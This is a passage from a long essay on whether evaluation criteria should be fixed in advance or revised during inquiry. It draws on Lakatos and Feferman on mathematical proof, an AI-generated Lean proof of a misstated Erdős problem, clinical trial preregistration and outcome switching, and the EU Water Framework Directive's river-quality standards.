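The logician Solomon Feferman (1981) accepts much of this history but not the conclusions Lakatos drew from it. In *The Logic of Mathematical Discovery Vs. the Logical Structure of Mathematics*, he argues that mathematicians' tests for whether they have a proof are informal but "fairly decisive", and that ordinary logic can describe what happened. Cauchy wanted to show that everything with property A (being a polyhedron) has property B (obeying the formula). His proof relied on every polyhedron also having some further properties, such as flattening when a face is removed. The frame lacks one of these, so the class adds it to A and gets a true theorem. On this account, the class changes the theorem it is proving but not the rules of inference.

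Feferman also thinks the method explains much less of mathematics than Lakatos suggests. Lakatos worked through only two cases in detail and dated the discovery of the method to the 1840s, which leaves most of the history of mathematics unexplained. All of Lakatos's conjectures have the form "everything that is A is also B". Many results do not, for instance that 641 divides 2³² + 1. Anyone can confirm this by long division, which leaves no room to redefine 641. Feferman adds that people have understood the whole numbers clearly throughout the history of number theory, and that mathematicians introduced imaginary numbers without a counterexample forcing them to.

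His criticism of the method's scope is convincing. Whether the standard of proof stayed fixed is less clear, and his clearest example of Lakatos's method shows why. In 1821 Cauchy published a proof that if you add up infinitely many continuous functions and the sum settles to a definite value at every point, the sum is continuous too. Joseph Fourier had already found a series that seems to refute this:

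sin *x* − ½ sin 2*x* + ⅓ sin 3*x* − ¼ sin 4*x* + …

Every term is a smooth wave, but the graph of the sum is a row of sloping straight lines with a jump between each line and the next. Niels Henrik Abel pointed out the exception in 1826 and restricted himself to a safer class of functions. Philipp Seidel found the missing condition only in 1847, by examining the proof. The sum has to settle at a rate that does not depend on *x*, which mathematicians now call *uniform convergence*. So a faulty proof stood for 26 years under the tests, although a series that refuted it was already in circulation.

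Lakatos went further and claimed that the criterion of rigour itself had changed several times. The Pythagoreans trusted only arithmetical proofs, until they found that no fraction equals the square root of 2. Their successors trusted geometry, until misleading diagrams discredited it and nineteenth-century mathematicians returned to arithmetic. But people can apply a standard badly without the standard having changed. If Cauchy had tried to flatten a frame, he would have seen that his first step failed. He could have recognized that error by his own standard, much as a particle theorist could measure Fresnel's fringes. Disputes about which forms of inference are sound are harder to explain as errors in applying a standard. Feferman notes that constructive mathematicians accept fewer forms of inference than most of their colleagues do. Even so, a mathematician can say which rules she is using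 before she begins.

### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematicians can now fix those rules in a computer program. In a *proof assistant* such as Lean, a person or another program writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language, and a small central program checks that every step follows from the ones before. It applies the same rules whoever wrote the proof and however much anyone wants the theorem to be true. Lakatos conceded that a machine could in principle check a formal proof this way, though he thought no mathematician would be interested in such dreary work.

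This is about as fixed as a criterion can be, but it applies only to the step from the assumptions to the conclusion. If someone defined a polyhedron in Lean the way Baltzer suggested, as a solid for which V − E + F = 2, the proof that every polyhedron obeys Euler's formula would take one line. Lean would accept it, as it would any correct proof, even one that nobody has reason to care about.

In November 2025, the mathematician Boris Alexeev gave a Lean version of a problem by Paul Erdős to Aristotle, an AI system built by the company Harmonic. Within hours, Aristotle produced a proof that passed Lean's check. One instance of the problem is whether we can make every sufficiently large whole number by adding powers of 3, 4 and 7, using each power of each base at most once. The general problem allows other sets of bases, provided that the fractions 1/(*d* − 1), one for each base *d*, add up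 to at least 1. For 3, 4 and 7, the fractions are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, which add up to exactly 1.

If 1 counts as a power of each base, the answer is yes. In order of size, the available numbers are 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, 27, 49 and so on. Each is at most one more than the sum of all those before it. For example, the first five add up to 10, and every number from 1 to 10 is a sum of some of them. Including 7 extends this range to 17. The condition on the fractions guarantees that the range keeps growing forever without gaps.

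The mathematician Terence Tao explained that Erdős had posed the problem in three papers and left out a key condition in two of them. In the version he published with three co-authors in 1996, 1 does not count as a power. The list then starts 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, which cannot make 5, 6 or 8, and it is much harder to show that the gaps eventually stop. The Lean statement followed the easier wording. Feferman had written that putting mathematical statements into logical form is "essentially unproblematic", and here the main trouble was in the wording being translated, which did not state the problem people wanted solved.

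Mathematicians who said the proof solved the wrong problem were rejecting an answer after seeing it, arguing that the question had meant something else. Jonquières had argued similarly about the picture frame. But these mathematicians could point to the 1996 paper, which had excluded 1 almost thirty years before there was a proof to object to. Without that paper, they could still have called the easier problem less interesting, but they would have had little evidence that it was the wrong one.

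## Clinical trials: outcomes fixed before the data

The 1996 paper could settle which problem Erdős had posed because it was older than the proof. Medical researchers try to create a similar document for every trial. Before enrolling patients, they enter the trial in a public registry and name its *primary outcome*, the result by which they will judge the treatment, such as deaths within a year. They list less important results as secondary outcomes. This is a form of preregistration, and it provides the strongest argument for fixing criteria first, because anyone can calculate how often researchers will go wrong without it.

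### How many chances a useless drug gets

Suppose a drug does nothing. Researchers compare patients who take it with patients who take a placebo, and by convention they call a difference *statistically significant* if luck alone would produce one at least that large no more than 5 per cent of the time. On any single outcome, the useless drug therefore has a 95 per cent chance of correctly appearing to do nothing. If the researchers test *k* outcomes, and these are independent of one another, the chance that none is significant is 0.95 multiplied by itself *k* times. The chance of at least one false positive is

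1 − 0.95ᵏ

Some false positives make the drug look harmful. Each outcome has a 2.5 per cent chance of a false positive in the drug's favour, so the chance of at least one among k independent outcomes is 1 − 0.975ᵏ.

| Outcomes tested | At least one false positive | At least one in the drug's favour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 2.5% |
| 5 | 22.6% | 11.9% |
| 10 | 40.1% | 22.4% |
| 20 | 64.2% | 39.7% |

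Real outcomes overlap, as the library's requirements did. Patients in less pain, for instance, usually walk further. This overlap lowers the figures, and if all 20 outcomes always moved together, the chance of a false positive would fall back to 5 per cent. But researchers can also measure pain at four weeks or eight, and in all patients or only older ones, which gives them more outcomes to choose from.

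Researchers could test all 20 outcomes and demand stronger evidence for each. If they divide the usual 5 per cent threshold by 20 and count a result as significant only at the 0.25 per cent level, the overall chance of a false positive stays just under 5 per cent. But they will miss more drugs that work. A trial with an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect at the 5 per cent level has only about a 41 per cent chance at the 0.25 per cent level. Naming one primary outcome avoids this loss. With either method, readers need to know how many outcomes the researchers could have reported, and the simplest way to show them is a dated list.

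### Why one honest test is not enough

Many researchers run only one test and report it whatever it shows. Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, argue that the stated error rate can be wrong for them too. They distinguish four procedures:

1. Run the only test the study allows.
2. Choose one of several possible tests before seeing the data, and run it.
3. Look at the data, choose the test that makes most sense in light of them, and run only that one.
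4. Run many tests and report the best.

When critics suspect researchers of running many tests, the researchers often reply, truthfully, that they ran only one, and assume this shows they chose it beforehand. Gelman and Loken think most of them chose the test after looking at the data and would have chosen a different one if the data had come out differently.

One of Gelman and Loken's examples is an experiment in which the psychologist Daryl Bem reported that students could foresee where erotic pictures would appear on a screen, though not where other pictures would. Bem said that he had formed the hypothesis about erotic pictures in advance, and Gelman and Loken do not doubt this. But many different results could have counted as confirming it. They point out that if the students had done significantly worse than chance on those pictures, Bem could have said that arousal was interfering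 with their foresight.

The error is easiest to calculate when a researcher leaves only the direction of an effect open. Suppose she wants to know whether a drug changes blood pressure. She sees that the average is lower in the patients who took it, so she tests whether the drug lowers blood pressure. If the average had been higher, she would have tested whether the drug raises it. Each test has a 5 per cent chance of finding an effect when the drug has none, so choosing the test to match the data raises her error rate to 10 per cent. Devezer, Navarro and colleagues (2021), in *The case for formal methodology in scientific reform*, found this doubling when they simulated a million such tests.

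The 5 per cent is a claim about how often her procedure would go wrong if she repeated it, and on some of those repetitions she would run the other test. She is therefore judged partly by tests she never ran, which may seem unfair, and Gelman and Loken admit that the reasoning is somewhat paradoxical.

Psychologists use the term *HARKing* ("hypothesizing after the results are known") for presenting a hypothesis that came from the data as if it had come first. A researcher can do this without lying, because once she has seen the result, she may sincerely remember having expected it. Others can use the registry entry to check whether she did.

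### What happened to large heart trials

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) compared 55 large trials of heart drugs and dietary supplements funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. None of the 30 trials published before 2000 had been registered before publication, whereas all 25 later ones had. Seventeen of the earlier trials (57 per cent) showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with only 2 of the later ones (8 per cent).

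Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on another cardiovascular outcome. If the researchers had been free to present those benefits as their main results, the record after 2000 might have looked much like the earlier one.

Kaplan and Irvin checked several other explanations. Researchers compared the treatment with a placebo about as often in both periods. Unpublished trials could not explain much, since researchers publish nearly all trials of this size. But ordinary care for heart patients had improved, which makes it harder for a new drug to add any benefit. The institute had also become more involved in designing the trials. Kaplan and Irvin say they cannot show that registration caused the change.

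The earlier and later trials also measured different outcomes. Of the 30 earlier trials listed, 16 had a primary outcome such as blood pressure, weight or the narrowing of an artery, which a drug can often change more easily than it can prevent a death. Only 4 of the 25 later trials did. Among the remaining trials, which counted events such as strokes, heart attacks and deaths, 7 of 14 earlier ones and 1 of 21 later ones showed a benefit. A few trials are hard to classify, but the change in outcomes cannot explain the whole fall in the share of trials showing a benefit.

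Results from psychology are less encouraging for preregistration. Van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues (*Preregistration in practice*, 2024) compared 193 preregistered studies with 193 related studies that were not preregistered. They expected a lower proportion of positive results among the preregistered studies but did not find one. One possible reason is that psychologists do not always follow their plans. Devezer and colleagues cite an examination of 16 preregistered papers in one leading journal, which found that the research had often departed from the preregistered plans.

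### Outcomes switched without notice

Doctors do not always keep to their plans either. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) checked every trial that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. They compared the outcomes in each report with those in the trial's written plan (the protocol), or in the registry if they could find no protocol from before the trial began. Of the 67 trials, 58 had undeclared discrepancies.

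The researchers correctly reported 76 per cent of the 97 primary outcomes and 55 per cent of the 818 secondary outcomes they had named in advance. They also added 365 new outcomes, more than five per trial, without saying that they were new.

Goldacre and colleagues counted a switched outcome as correctly reported if the paper declared the switch. They were following CONSORT, a set of guidelines for reporting trials that all five journals were listed as endorsing. CONSORT allows researchers to change outcomes after a trial starts if they report the change and give reasons. Goldacre and colleagues did not assess whether the undeclared switches made the treatments look better. An earlier review they cite found eight studies of that question, in which switching favoured significant results in about half the trials.

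Goldacre's team wrote to the journals about all 58 trials, and the journals published 23 of the letters. The editors of *Annals of Internal Medicine* replied that outcomes named in advance can turn out to be poor ones, and that pre-specification "is not an altar at which to worship". Someone who believes that criteria can emerge during an inquiry could make the same argument. It is a fair defence of changing an outcome, but not of doing so without telling the reader. The *New England Journal of Medicine* said that interested readers could compare the documents themselves, a comparison that took Goldacre's team between one and seven hours per trial.

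The team also changed its own plan. It added two outcomes at the end of the project, one because editors had said that protocols were more reliable than registries, and labelled both as additions.

### Drugs that met the wrong criterion

When hospitals began to monitor heart patients continuously in the late 1960s, doctors noticed that many had extra beats starting in the heart's lower chambers. They suspected these beats could lead to a fatal rhythm, so they gave drugs to suppress them. According to *Diagnostic and prognostic significance of premature ventricular complexes*, doctors did this for two decades without evidence from trials that the drugs helped.

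*Outcome based subgroup analysis* describes an early warning from a small trial of a drug called lorcainide. Researchers gave the drug to 48 patients who had probably had a heart attack and a placebo to 47 others. At six weeks, heart recordings showed severe arrhythmias in 2 of the 24 patients recorded on the drug and 13 of the 34 recorded on the placebo. By then, 9 patients on the drug and 1 on the placebo had died. The researchers concluded that lorcainide was an effective anti-arrhythmic drug and noted that they had not designed the study to evaluate survival.

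The researchers made 48 comparisons of arrhythmias, and 5 were significant at the 1 per cent level, when chance alone would produce about 0.5 on average. So the drug probably did suppress arrhythmias, although some patients were missing from the recordings because they had died. Preregistration would not have prevented the mistake, because the researchers could have named severe arrhythmias at week six as the outcome in advance, followed the plan exactly, and reached the same conclusion.

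The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether suppressing extra heartbeats saved lives. Its investigators enrolled heart attack survivors whose extra beats responded to one of the trial's drugs. According to *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, they gave encainide or flecainide to 755 patients and a placebo to 743. They stopped this part of the trial after following patients for an average of ten months, because those on the drugs were dying at about two and a half times the rate of those on placebo.

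Defenders of emergent criteria can point out that the doctors had chosen suppression of extra heartbeats as their criterion before any of these patients arrived, and had applied it consistently for twenty years. The criterion was bad even though it was fixed beforehand, and a doctor who looked only at the heart recordings would never have found out.

Defenders of fixed criteria can reply that the investigators exposed the error with another criterion fixed beforehand. Kaplan and Irvin list CAST's primary outcome as cardiac death or arrest. Doctors could not dismiss the result by objecting that survival was the wrong thing to count, since they had been suppressing the beats to prevent deaths. Their aim stayed the same, but they learned that suppression of the beats was a poor guide to whether a treatment achieved it.

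The lorcainide trial is harder to fit into a strict fixed-criteria account, because the deaths mattered even though they were not the primary outcome. *Outcome based subgroup analysis* puts the chance of so large a difference at about 1 per cent if the drug had no effect on survival. If researchers search 20 unlisted outcomes, they have an 18 per cent chance of finding at least one difference that unlikely by luck. But they don't need such a search to think of death. Doctors would have said beforehand that it mattered, so counting it afterwards articulated a standard they already held. They would surely have wanted to count the deaths if the difference had gone the other way, too.

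Fixing a trial's outcomes beforehand does not establish that its result holds for other kinds of patients. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors wrongly applied the CAST result to patients with other heart conditions, whom the trial had not included.

### Whether preregistration makes science better

In *Is Preregistration Worthwhile?* (2020), originally titled "Preregistration is redundant, at best", Szollosi and colleagues argue that a test tells us little if its statistical model matches the theory poorly, no matter when the researcher chose the model. If someone preregistered a random guess that a drug works best in left-handed people and turned out to be right, we would still have no reason to trust their next guess. They also see little reason to expect that writing a plan will lead a researcher to a better theory.

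Eric-Jan Wagenmakers, a psychologist who promotes preregistration, answered them sentence by sentence in *A Breakdown of “Preregistration is Redundant, at Best”*, on the blog Bayesian Spectacles. He agreed that preregistration cannot make up for a weak theory, but said its purpose was to keep researchers from unwittingly biasing results towards the hypothesis they like. He also said that the possibility of preregistering a bad study is no argument against preregistration, because people can use any good method in a bad study. He challenged his critics to name a theory in psychology so precise that it leaves a researcher only one way to analyse the data, and he doubted that they could.

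In *Unpacking the Disagreement*, Donkin and Szollosi replied that an explanation devised after the data can still be tested rigorously. If it has consequences beyond the facts it was invented to explain, other existing observations may contradict it. Wagenmakers had already accepted that old data can test a new theory if nobody used those data to construct it. Worrall says much the same about the long-known fringes that helped Fresnel win his prize. The remaining dispute is whether the observations that suggested an explanation can also test it. Wagenmakers has the better argument here, since the explanation was bound to fit them.

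Devezer and colleagues criticize the statistical argument. They say that a test is valid if its error rate is what the researcher claims, and that she can achieve this without preregistration. The researcher studying blood pressure chose the direction of her test after seeing the data, which doubled her error rate. She can correct this by requiring a larger difference before she calls the result significant. In a standard test on a large sample, the threshold would rise from 1.645 standard errors to 1.96, and a useless drug would again pass only 5 per cent of the time. In their simulations, tests with this kind of correction had the right error rate even though the hypothesis came from the data. Some tests that followed a plan exactly had the wrong error rate, because the plan was designed for data with a bell-shaped distribution and the actual data did not have one.

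This shows that preregistration is neither necessary nor sufficient for a valid test. But the correction works for the blood pressure trial because we know exactly what the researcher would have done with other data. It is much harder to apply to a researcher who looked at her spreadsheet and decided that walking distance was a more sensible outcome than pain. To correct for that choice, she would need to know which outcome she would have chosen for every other set of results, and she probably doesn't. If she had chosen the outcome in advance, she wouldn't need to work this out.

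Preregistration also spares readers from having to take the researcher's word. In *New paper*, Lakens (2024) describes it as a way to let others evaluate how severe a test was, meaning roughly how likely a false claim was to fail it. On this view, preregistering a poor test does not improve it, but makes its faults easier to find.

*Blinded analysis*, which Wagenmakers says astrophysicists commonly use, is another way to prevent this bias. In a drug trial, a colleague could shuffle the labels that show which patients took the drug. The analyst could then check for missing or implausible readings and choose a method that suits the data, without knowing which choice favoured the drug. Once she had chosen, the colleague would restore the labels.

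### Changes planned in advance and changes disclosed afterwards

Researchers can also write down beforehand how they will change a trial. Suppose they want to look at the results halfway through and stop if the drug is clearly working. If they use the 5 per cent significance level both then and at the end, a useless drug has about an 8 per cent chance of passing. If they use the 2.94 per cent level both times, its chance is 5 per cent. They can then act on the halfway results without making the stated error rate untrustworthy.

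Statisticians call this an *adaptive design*. On 25 June 2025 the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which regulators and drug companies agree on common rules, endorsed a draft guideline on such designs, *Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (E20), and opened it for consultation. Eglovitch (2025) reports in *ICH releases E20 guideline to assist sponsors in designing adaptive clinical trials* that the draft defines adaptive designs by their "prospectively planned modifications" in response to accumulating data. The guideline was still a draft in February 2026, and Eglovitch (2026) reported in *EU pharmaceutical groups suggest fixes to ICH E20 guideline* that drug companies generally praised it but objected to having to justify an adaptive design more thoroughly than an ordinary one.

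A defender of fixed criteria has little reason to object to an adaptive design, because the researchers fix the rule for making changes before they see any data. But they can write rules only for situations they foresee. For unforeseen situations, *Preregistration Is Hard, And Worthwhile* (Nosek, Beck and colleagues) calls preregistration "a plan, not a prison" and advises researchers to depart from the plan when that will improve the research. They should disclose every departure and, where possible, report the result of the original analysis beside the new one, according to the paper.

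Devezer and colleagues rightly object that disclosing a change does not correct the error rate. If the original analysis shows no benefit and the new one does, a reader who knows about the change still cannot calculate how often chance would produce that pair of results. But she can see that the benefit depends on the change, and ask whether the reasons for the change would have been just as good if it had made the drug look worse.

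Updated versions of SPIRIT, the guidelines for trial protocols, and CONSORT, the guidelines for trial reports, came out in 2025. Under CONSORT, researchers can still make changes after a trial has begun, but they should report important changes and the reasons for them, including any outcomes or analyses they did not specify beforehand. Under both guidelines, researchers should also describe patient and public involvement in the trial.

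### Fatigue in rheumatoid arthritis

Patients had already changed what researchers measure in rheumatoid arthritis, a disease in which the immune system attacks the joints. In the early 1990s specialists agreed on a *core outcome set*, a short list of outcomes that every trial of a treatment should report. The list included tender joints, swollen joints, pain, physical function, a blood test for inflammation, and overall ratings by the patient and the doctor, but not fatigue.

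A core outcome set makes it harder to switch outcomes, because readers know which outcomes to expect and can see when one is missing. Researchers still need to name a primary outcome, because testing several outcomes raises the chance of a false positive. If a trial of a useless drug tests seven independent outcomes at the 5 per cent level, the chance of at least one false positive is about 30 per cent.

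An international group of specialists called OMERACT maintained the set. In 2002 the group invited patients to its conference for the first time, and the patients said fatigue was one of the worst parts of the disease. Researchers then examined whether the available questionnaires could measure fatigue reliably and detect changes in it. In 2006 OMERACT recommended that rheumatoid arthritis trials measure fatigue alongside the core set wherever possible.

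Suppose two drugs reduce swelling and pain equally, but only one leaves patients less tired. Under the original core set the drugs are equally good, but once fatigue counts, the one that reduces it is better. The specialists kept their aim of effective treatment and added a criterion for judging it. The new criterion put into words what had bothered patients all along, but many of the specialists had to learn that fatigue mattered.

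The criteria changed between trials but stayed fixed within each one. Researchers planning a trial in 2007 could name fatigue as an outcome before they enrolled anyone, and then keep to it. Researchers whose trial had begun in 2001 could not simply add it, because they might have no record of how tired the patients were at the start.

The patients at the 2002 conference were describing their illness, not choosing between two drugs whose results they had seen, so their new criterion is much less suspect than one a drug's makers propose after a disappointing trial. But patients in trials during the 1990s were often just as tired, and researchers could have asked them about it.

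## Good status for European rivers: goals revised by those who pursue them

Patients could add fatigue to the outcomes of arthritis trials because specialists chose to invite them to a conference. Some legal scholars think public bodies should revise their goals in a similar way, but routinely. Dorf and Sabel (1998) named this approach in *A Constitution of Democratic Experimentalism*. They thought American life had become too varied and changeable for Congress and its expert agencies to govern by detailed rules written in advance. They saw an alternative emerging in community policing, child protection and the regulation of nuclear power plants.

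Sabel and Simon (2017), in *Democratic Experimentalism*, start from Dewey's view that people should revise their policies in the light of what happens when they act on them. They describe a cycle:

1. A centre, such as a national government, consults local units, such as school districts. Together they set a goal in general terms, for instance "adequate education", and some provisional measures of progress towards it.
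2. The local units choose their own means.
3. They report their results, which the centre compares with those of units that tried something else. A unit that is not making progress has to explain what it will change.
4. The centre and the units use what they have learned to revise the goal, the measures and the procedure itself, and then start again.

The people who pursue the goal therefore help decide what it means. Sabel and Simon think this makes sense when nobody at the centre knows exactly what to ask for, because the answer depends on facts not yet discovered. The danger is that a unit that is doing badly will propose an easier goal.

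### Rules that staff can change

The cycle relies on four practices, which Sabel and Simon find in organizations such as Toyota and the US Navy's nuclear submarine programme. A hospital could use all four. Under *rolling rules*, a nurse may withhold a scheduled dose if giving it would defeat the rule's purpose, but she has to report it. If reviewers agree with her, the hospital rewrites the rule. In *root-cause analysis*, staff investigating an unexpected death look beyond the nurse who picked up the wrong drug and ask, for example, why two drugs came in nearly identical boxes. In *peer review*, doctors explain particular cases to colleagues, who question them and judge what they did. In *performance measurement*, the hospital tracks both whether staff follow the rules, such as those on washing hands, and whether fewer patients get infections. If staff wash their hands more often but infections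 do not fall, the hospital should reconsider the rule.

A nurse who reports breaking a rule acts much like a researcher who discloses a change to a trial's outcome measures. But the hospital then also decides whether other staff should depart from the rule in the same way. Sabel and Simon admit that managers can adopt all four practices and produce only paperwork, or use them to tighten their control over staff.

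### What makes a river good

"Good water status", another of Sabel and Simon's general goals, comes from the European Union's *Directive 2000/60/EC* (2000), the Water Framework Directive. Member states have to prevent their waters from deteriorating and bring them to good status, which for a river or lake means good chemical and ecological status. They judge chemical status by measuring pollutants against legal limits, and ecological status by putting each river in one of five classes: high, good, moderate, poor or bad. A river's ecological status is good if its plants and animals differ only slightly from those of an undisturbed river of the same type, and moderate if they "deviate moderately".

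Those words leave a lot open, so ecologists turn them into a number, the *ecological quality ratio*:

ratio = observed value / value expected in undisturbed conditions

Suppose an undisturbed river of a certain type would contain 30 kinds of insects and other small invertebrates, and ecologists find 24 in a river of that type. The ratio is 24/30, or 0.80. If their country draws the line between good and moderate at 0.75, the river is rated good. But if they had expected 36 kinds, the ratio would be 0.67 and the river would be rated moderate. Much of lowland Europe has hardly any undisturbed rivers left, so ecologists have to estimate the expected number from old records, models or similar rivers elsewhere.

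Each country developed its own assessment methods, and Europe now has about 300. A country could therefore have had its rivers rated good by choosing a lenient method. To prevent this, the member states compare their class boundaries in an exercise called *intercalibration*. In one case, countries from Ireland to Estonia compared how they judged rivers by their diatoms, microscopic algae that grow on stones. They converted every national boundary to a common scale and accepted any that fell within 0.05 of the median.

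Suppose five countries' boundaries between good and moderate come out at 0.74, 0.72, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.58. The median is 0.70, so the fifth country has to raise its boundary to at least 0.65. A river there that scores 0.61 drops from good to moderate, though its water hasn't changed. In the terms used for the library's panel, the countries have kept their criterion and corrected a measure.

The first results became law in *Commission Decision 2008/915/EC* (2008), and there have now been four rounds. According to the European Commission, the countries also have a procedure for checking new or revised methods against the agreed definition of good status. A country can therefore adopt a better method later, but it has to show that the method doesn't make good status easier to reach.

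Intercalibration has the same weakness as Regnault's comparison of thermometers. If most countries set the boundary too low, the median will be too low as well. The results also have to fit the directive's definitions, but their phrase "only slightly" is too vague to expose an error that most countries share. Countries have a reason to object if one of them is lenient, since that country may send dirtier water downstream and spare its factories the cost of cleaning up, but they have much less reason to object if all of them are lenient.

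### The worst element decides

Ecologists assess several elements of a river, such as its fish, invertebrates and plants, and the one with the lowest class determines the class of the whole river. The argument for this rule is that a river without fish is not healthy, however many insects it has. If countries could average the elements, they could make up for missing fish by improving whichever element was cheapest to improve.

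The rule also makes a good river more likely to fail by mistake. Suppose a river really is good on four elements, and each method has a 90 per cent chance of showing this. If the errors are independent, the river passes on all four with probability 0.9⁴, or about 66 per cent. Each extra element gives a healthy river another chance to fail, just as extra outcomes give a useless drug more chances to pass a trial. The rule can also hide progress, because a river that has gone from three failing elements to one still fails.

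We Demain's *L'eau, nouvelle cible de la "simplification" européenne* cites figures from the European Environment Agency showing that 39.5 per cent of the EU's surface waters had good or high ecological status in 2021. The agency's figure in 2018 was about 40 per cent, so there is little sign of improvement. For chemical status, the last European assessment put the share at no more than 29 per cent. This record is hard to interpret because some rivers have probably improved without changing class, countries have started to monitor more elements, and nobody knows what European rivers would be like without the directive.

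### Dredging the Weser

Experimentalists want rules that people can revise, but someone who lives beside a river may prefer a rule that she can enforce. The German environmental group BUND relied on one when it sued to stop the authorities from deepening the Weser so that bigger ships could reach Bremerhaven and Bremen. The German court asked the European Court of Justice what the directive meant by "deterioration". One answer was that a river deteriorates only when its overall class falls. Consider a river like this one:

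| | Before dredging | After dredging |
|---|---|---|
| Fish | moderate | moderate |
| Invertebrates | good | moderate |
| Plants | good | good |
| Whole river | moderate | moderate |

By that definition nothing has deteriorated, because the condition of the fish had already put the river in the moderate class. A country could let the invertebrates and plants decline to the level of the fish without breaking the law. A river already in the lowest class would have no protection, because it could not drop any further.

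In July 2015 the Court rejected this reading. It held that a river deteriorates as soon as any one element falls by a class, and that any further decline in an element already in the lowest class also counts. Authorities must refuse permission for a project that may cause such a decline, unless it qualifies for an exemption. The next year the German court ruled that the approval for the Weser was unlawful.

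People often cite the Weser case as an example of the value of binding standards, but the standard was imprecise until the Court clarified it. The judges chose between two meanings of a vague word fifteen years after the directive became law, with a particular project in front of them. Their position still differed from that of the library's panel, because they had no stake in the port, they had to publish their reasons, and their ruling would also apply to projects they might have welcomed.

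If the directive had only required Germany to report its results and compare them with other countries', BUND could have sued over a missing report but not over the dredging. Sabel and Simon answer that courts should mainly enforce the duties to plan, monitor and reassess, and add requirements about results once experience shows what to require. They also recommend *penalty defaults*, harsh rules that apply until the parties agree on something better. Under the US Endangered Species Act, for instance, a developer may not damage the habitat of a listed species unless the authorities accept a plan to limit the harm. Support from the people affected is an important test of that plan.

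The Court's rule on deterioration can serve a similar purpose. A project that would lower one element by a class cannot go ahead unless its promoters show, among other things, that its benefits are important enough, that there is no better way to get them, and that the damage will be limited as far as possible. But promoters have a reason to produce this evidence only if getting the rule changed isn't easier.

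### Missing the target and moving it

Member states were supposed to reach good status by 2015, with extensions to 2027. They can also set a lower objective for a river if the normal one is unachievable or disproportionately expensive. They have to explain the lower objective in a published plan and review it every six years. A lower objective is reasonable for a stream that has carried metal from an abandoned mine for a century, if nobody knows how to stop the leak. But a government that put off building sewage works until the last moment can also say that meeting the deadline has become too expensive.

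The European Environmental Bureau's *Complaint to the European Ombudsman* (2026) quotes the Commission as reporting in February 2025 that several countries already intended to make "extensive use of exemptions in 2027". The bureau, a federation of environmental groups, submitted the complaint with four other organizations. Mining companies also expect trouble in 2027. Raw Materials Europe (2026), which represents them, questions whether every member state can reach the goals in practice and wants the EU to revise the directive itself.

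The EU has already changed some of the rules. It must review its list of water pollutants every six years, and a revised list came into force on 11 May 2026. According to the European Commission's *Water Framework Directive*, the list includes certain PFAS, long-lasting synthetic chemicals that were not a concern when the EU wrote the original directive. After scientists found new dangers, the EU added criteria that made good status harder to reach.

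The same law also made the ban on deterioration more flexible. The Brussels Times' *New EU water guidance targets mining, environmental goals* mentions simplified procedures for projects that harm a river only for a short time, or that move pollution without increasing the total. In a briefing on the reform, the European Environmental Bureau (2026) says that the member states, which have to meet the standard, added exemptions while negotiating the law. But according to Water News Europe's *WFD revision*, the mining industry complained that the law also adopted the Court's "far too strict" definition of deterioration.

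A further revision may follow. On 3 December 2025, in a plan to secure the supply of critical raw materials such as lithium, the Commission announced that it would "review and revise" the Water Framework Directive by mid-2026. In March 2026 it asked for evidence, and particularly invited mining companies to describe the problems the directive caused them. A week before the December announcement, the Commission's own environment department had argued that most difficulties with permits came from how countries applied the directive. The environmental groups obtained the department's comments and cite them in their complaint.

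More than 3,000 people and organizations responded, and most opposed any weakening of the directive. The number of responses is weak evidence, since campaigners on either side can ask their supporters to write in. It matters more that, according to the Commission's own summary, many scientific organizations and public authorities saw no concrete evidence that the directive was holding up permits. But six member states had told the EU's auditors that nature protection, particularly under the Water Framework Directive and a law on habitats, was one cause of delays to mining. According to the European Environmental Bureau's *Commission skipped due process in revising water law* (2026), Swedish authorities have since granted permits to supposed examples of the directive blocking mines. These permits are evidence against the claim that the directive blocks such projects, though it may still delay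 them.

On 8 September 2026 the groups took their complaint to the European Ombudsman, who can investigate the Commission but cannot overrule it. A Commission spokesperson quoted in Reuters' *EU faces complaint over plan to simplify more environmental laws* said that its dialogue with member states and others had been transparent and inclusive. The Commission then still planned to revise the directive in 2026.

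The environmental groups also have a stake, but the dates support their main criticism. In the experimentalists' cycle, governments compare results and then decide whether to revise the goal. Here the Commission announced a revision first and then asked for evidence. The mining companies may be right about permits, but the consultation could no longer show whether the Commission would have kept the directive unchanged if the companies had been wrong.

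### Hayek's followers and the trouble with local knowledge

Other critics of democratic experimentalism draw on the economist Friedrich Hayek, who thought that the knowledge a society needs is scattered among its members and no planner can collect it. Ralston (2012) argues in *Dewey and Hayek on Democratic Experimentalism* that Dorf and Sabel agree with Hayek about decentralization but make two mistakes he would have avoided.

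Because the experimentalists' cycle requires people to give reasons, it can neglect *tacit knowledge*, which people use without being able to state it. An angler who has fished a river for thirty years may know that something is wrong with it long before he can say what, so he may lose the argument to an official who can cite data. Ralston quotes Sabel as writing in 1995 that "there is no place here for tacit knowledge".

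Sabel and Simon reply that tacit knowledge is hard to test, hard to teach to newcomers and hard to hold anyone accountable for. The reply is fair, but people can test a judgement without making the judge explain it. A water agency could ask six experienced anglers to rank the same twenty rivers separately. If their rankings agree with one another but not with the official classes, the agency has a reason to look for something its methods miss, though it has less reason to look if the anglers disagree.

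Ralston argues that the other mistake is to underestimate *strategic action*. Dorf and Sabel recognize that interest groups can capture a legislature, but in his view they assume that people in small local bodies will set their own interests aside. He illustrates the problem with the *prisoner's dilemma* from game theory. Suppose two neighbouring countries can each set a strict or a lenient boundary for good status. Each country most prefers to be lenient while its neighbour is strict, because it then saves money and still receives clean water. It ranks both being strict second, both being lenient third, and being strict alone last. Leniency is therefore the better choice whatever the neighbour does, so both countries choose it and get their third preference instead of their second.

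Meeting again every six years doesn't necessarily help, because a country that catches another cheating may be lenient itself from then on. Ralston concludes that the participants need rewards for cooperating or penalties for not cooperating. Intercalibration provides some of that incentive, because a country has to bring an unusually lenient boundary into line with the others. But it does not stop the countries from agreeing on exemptions that suit them all.

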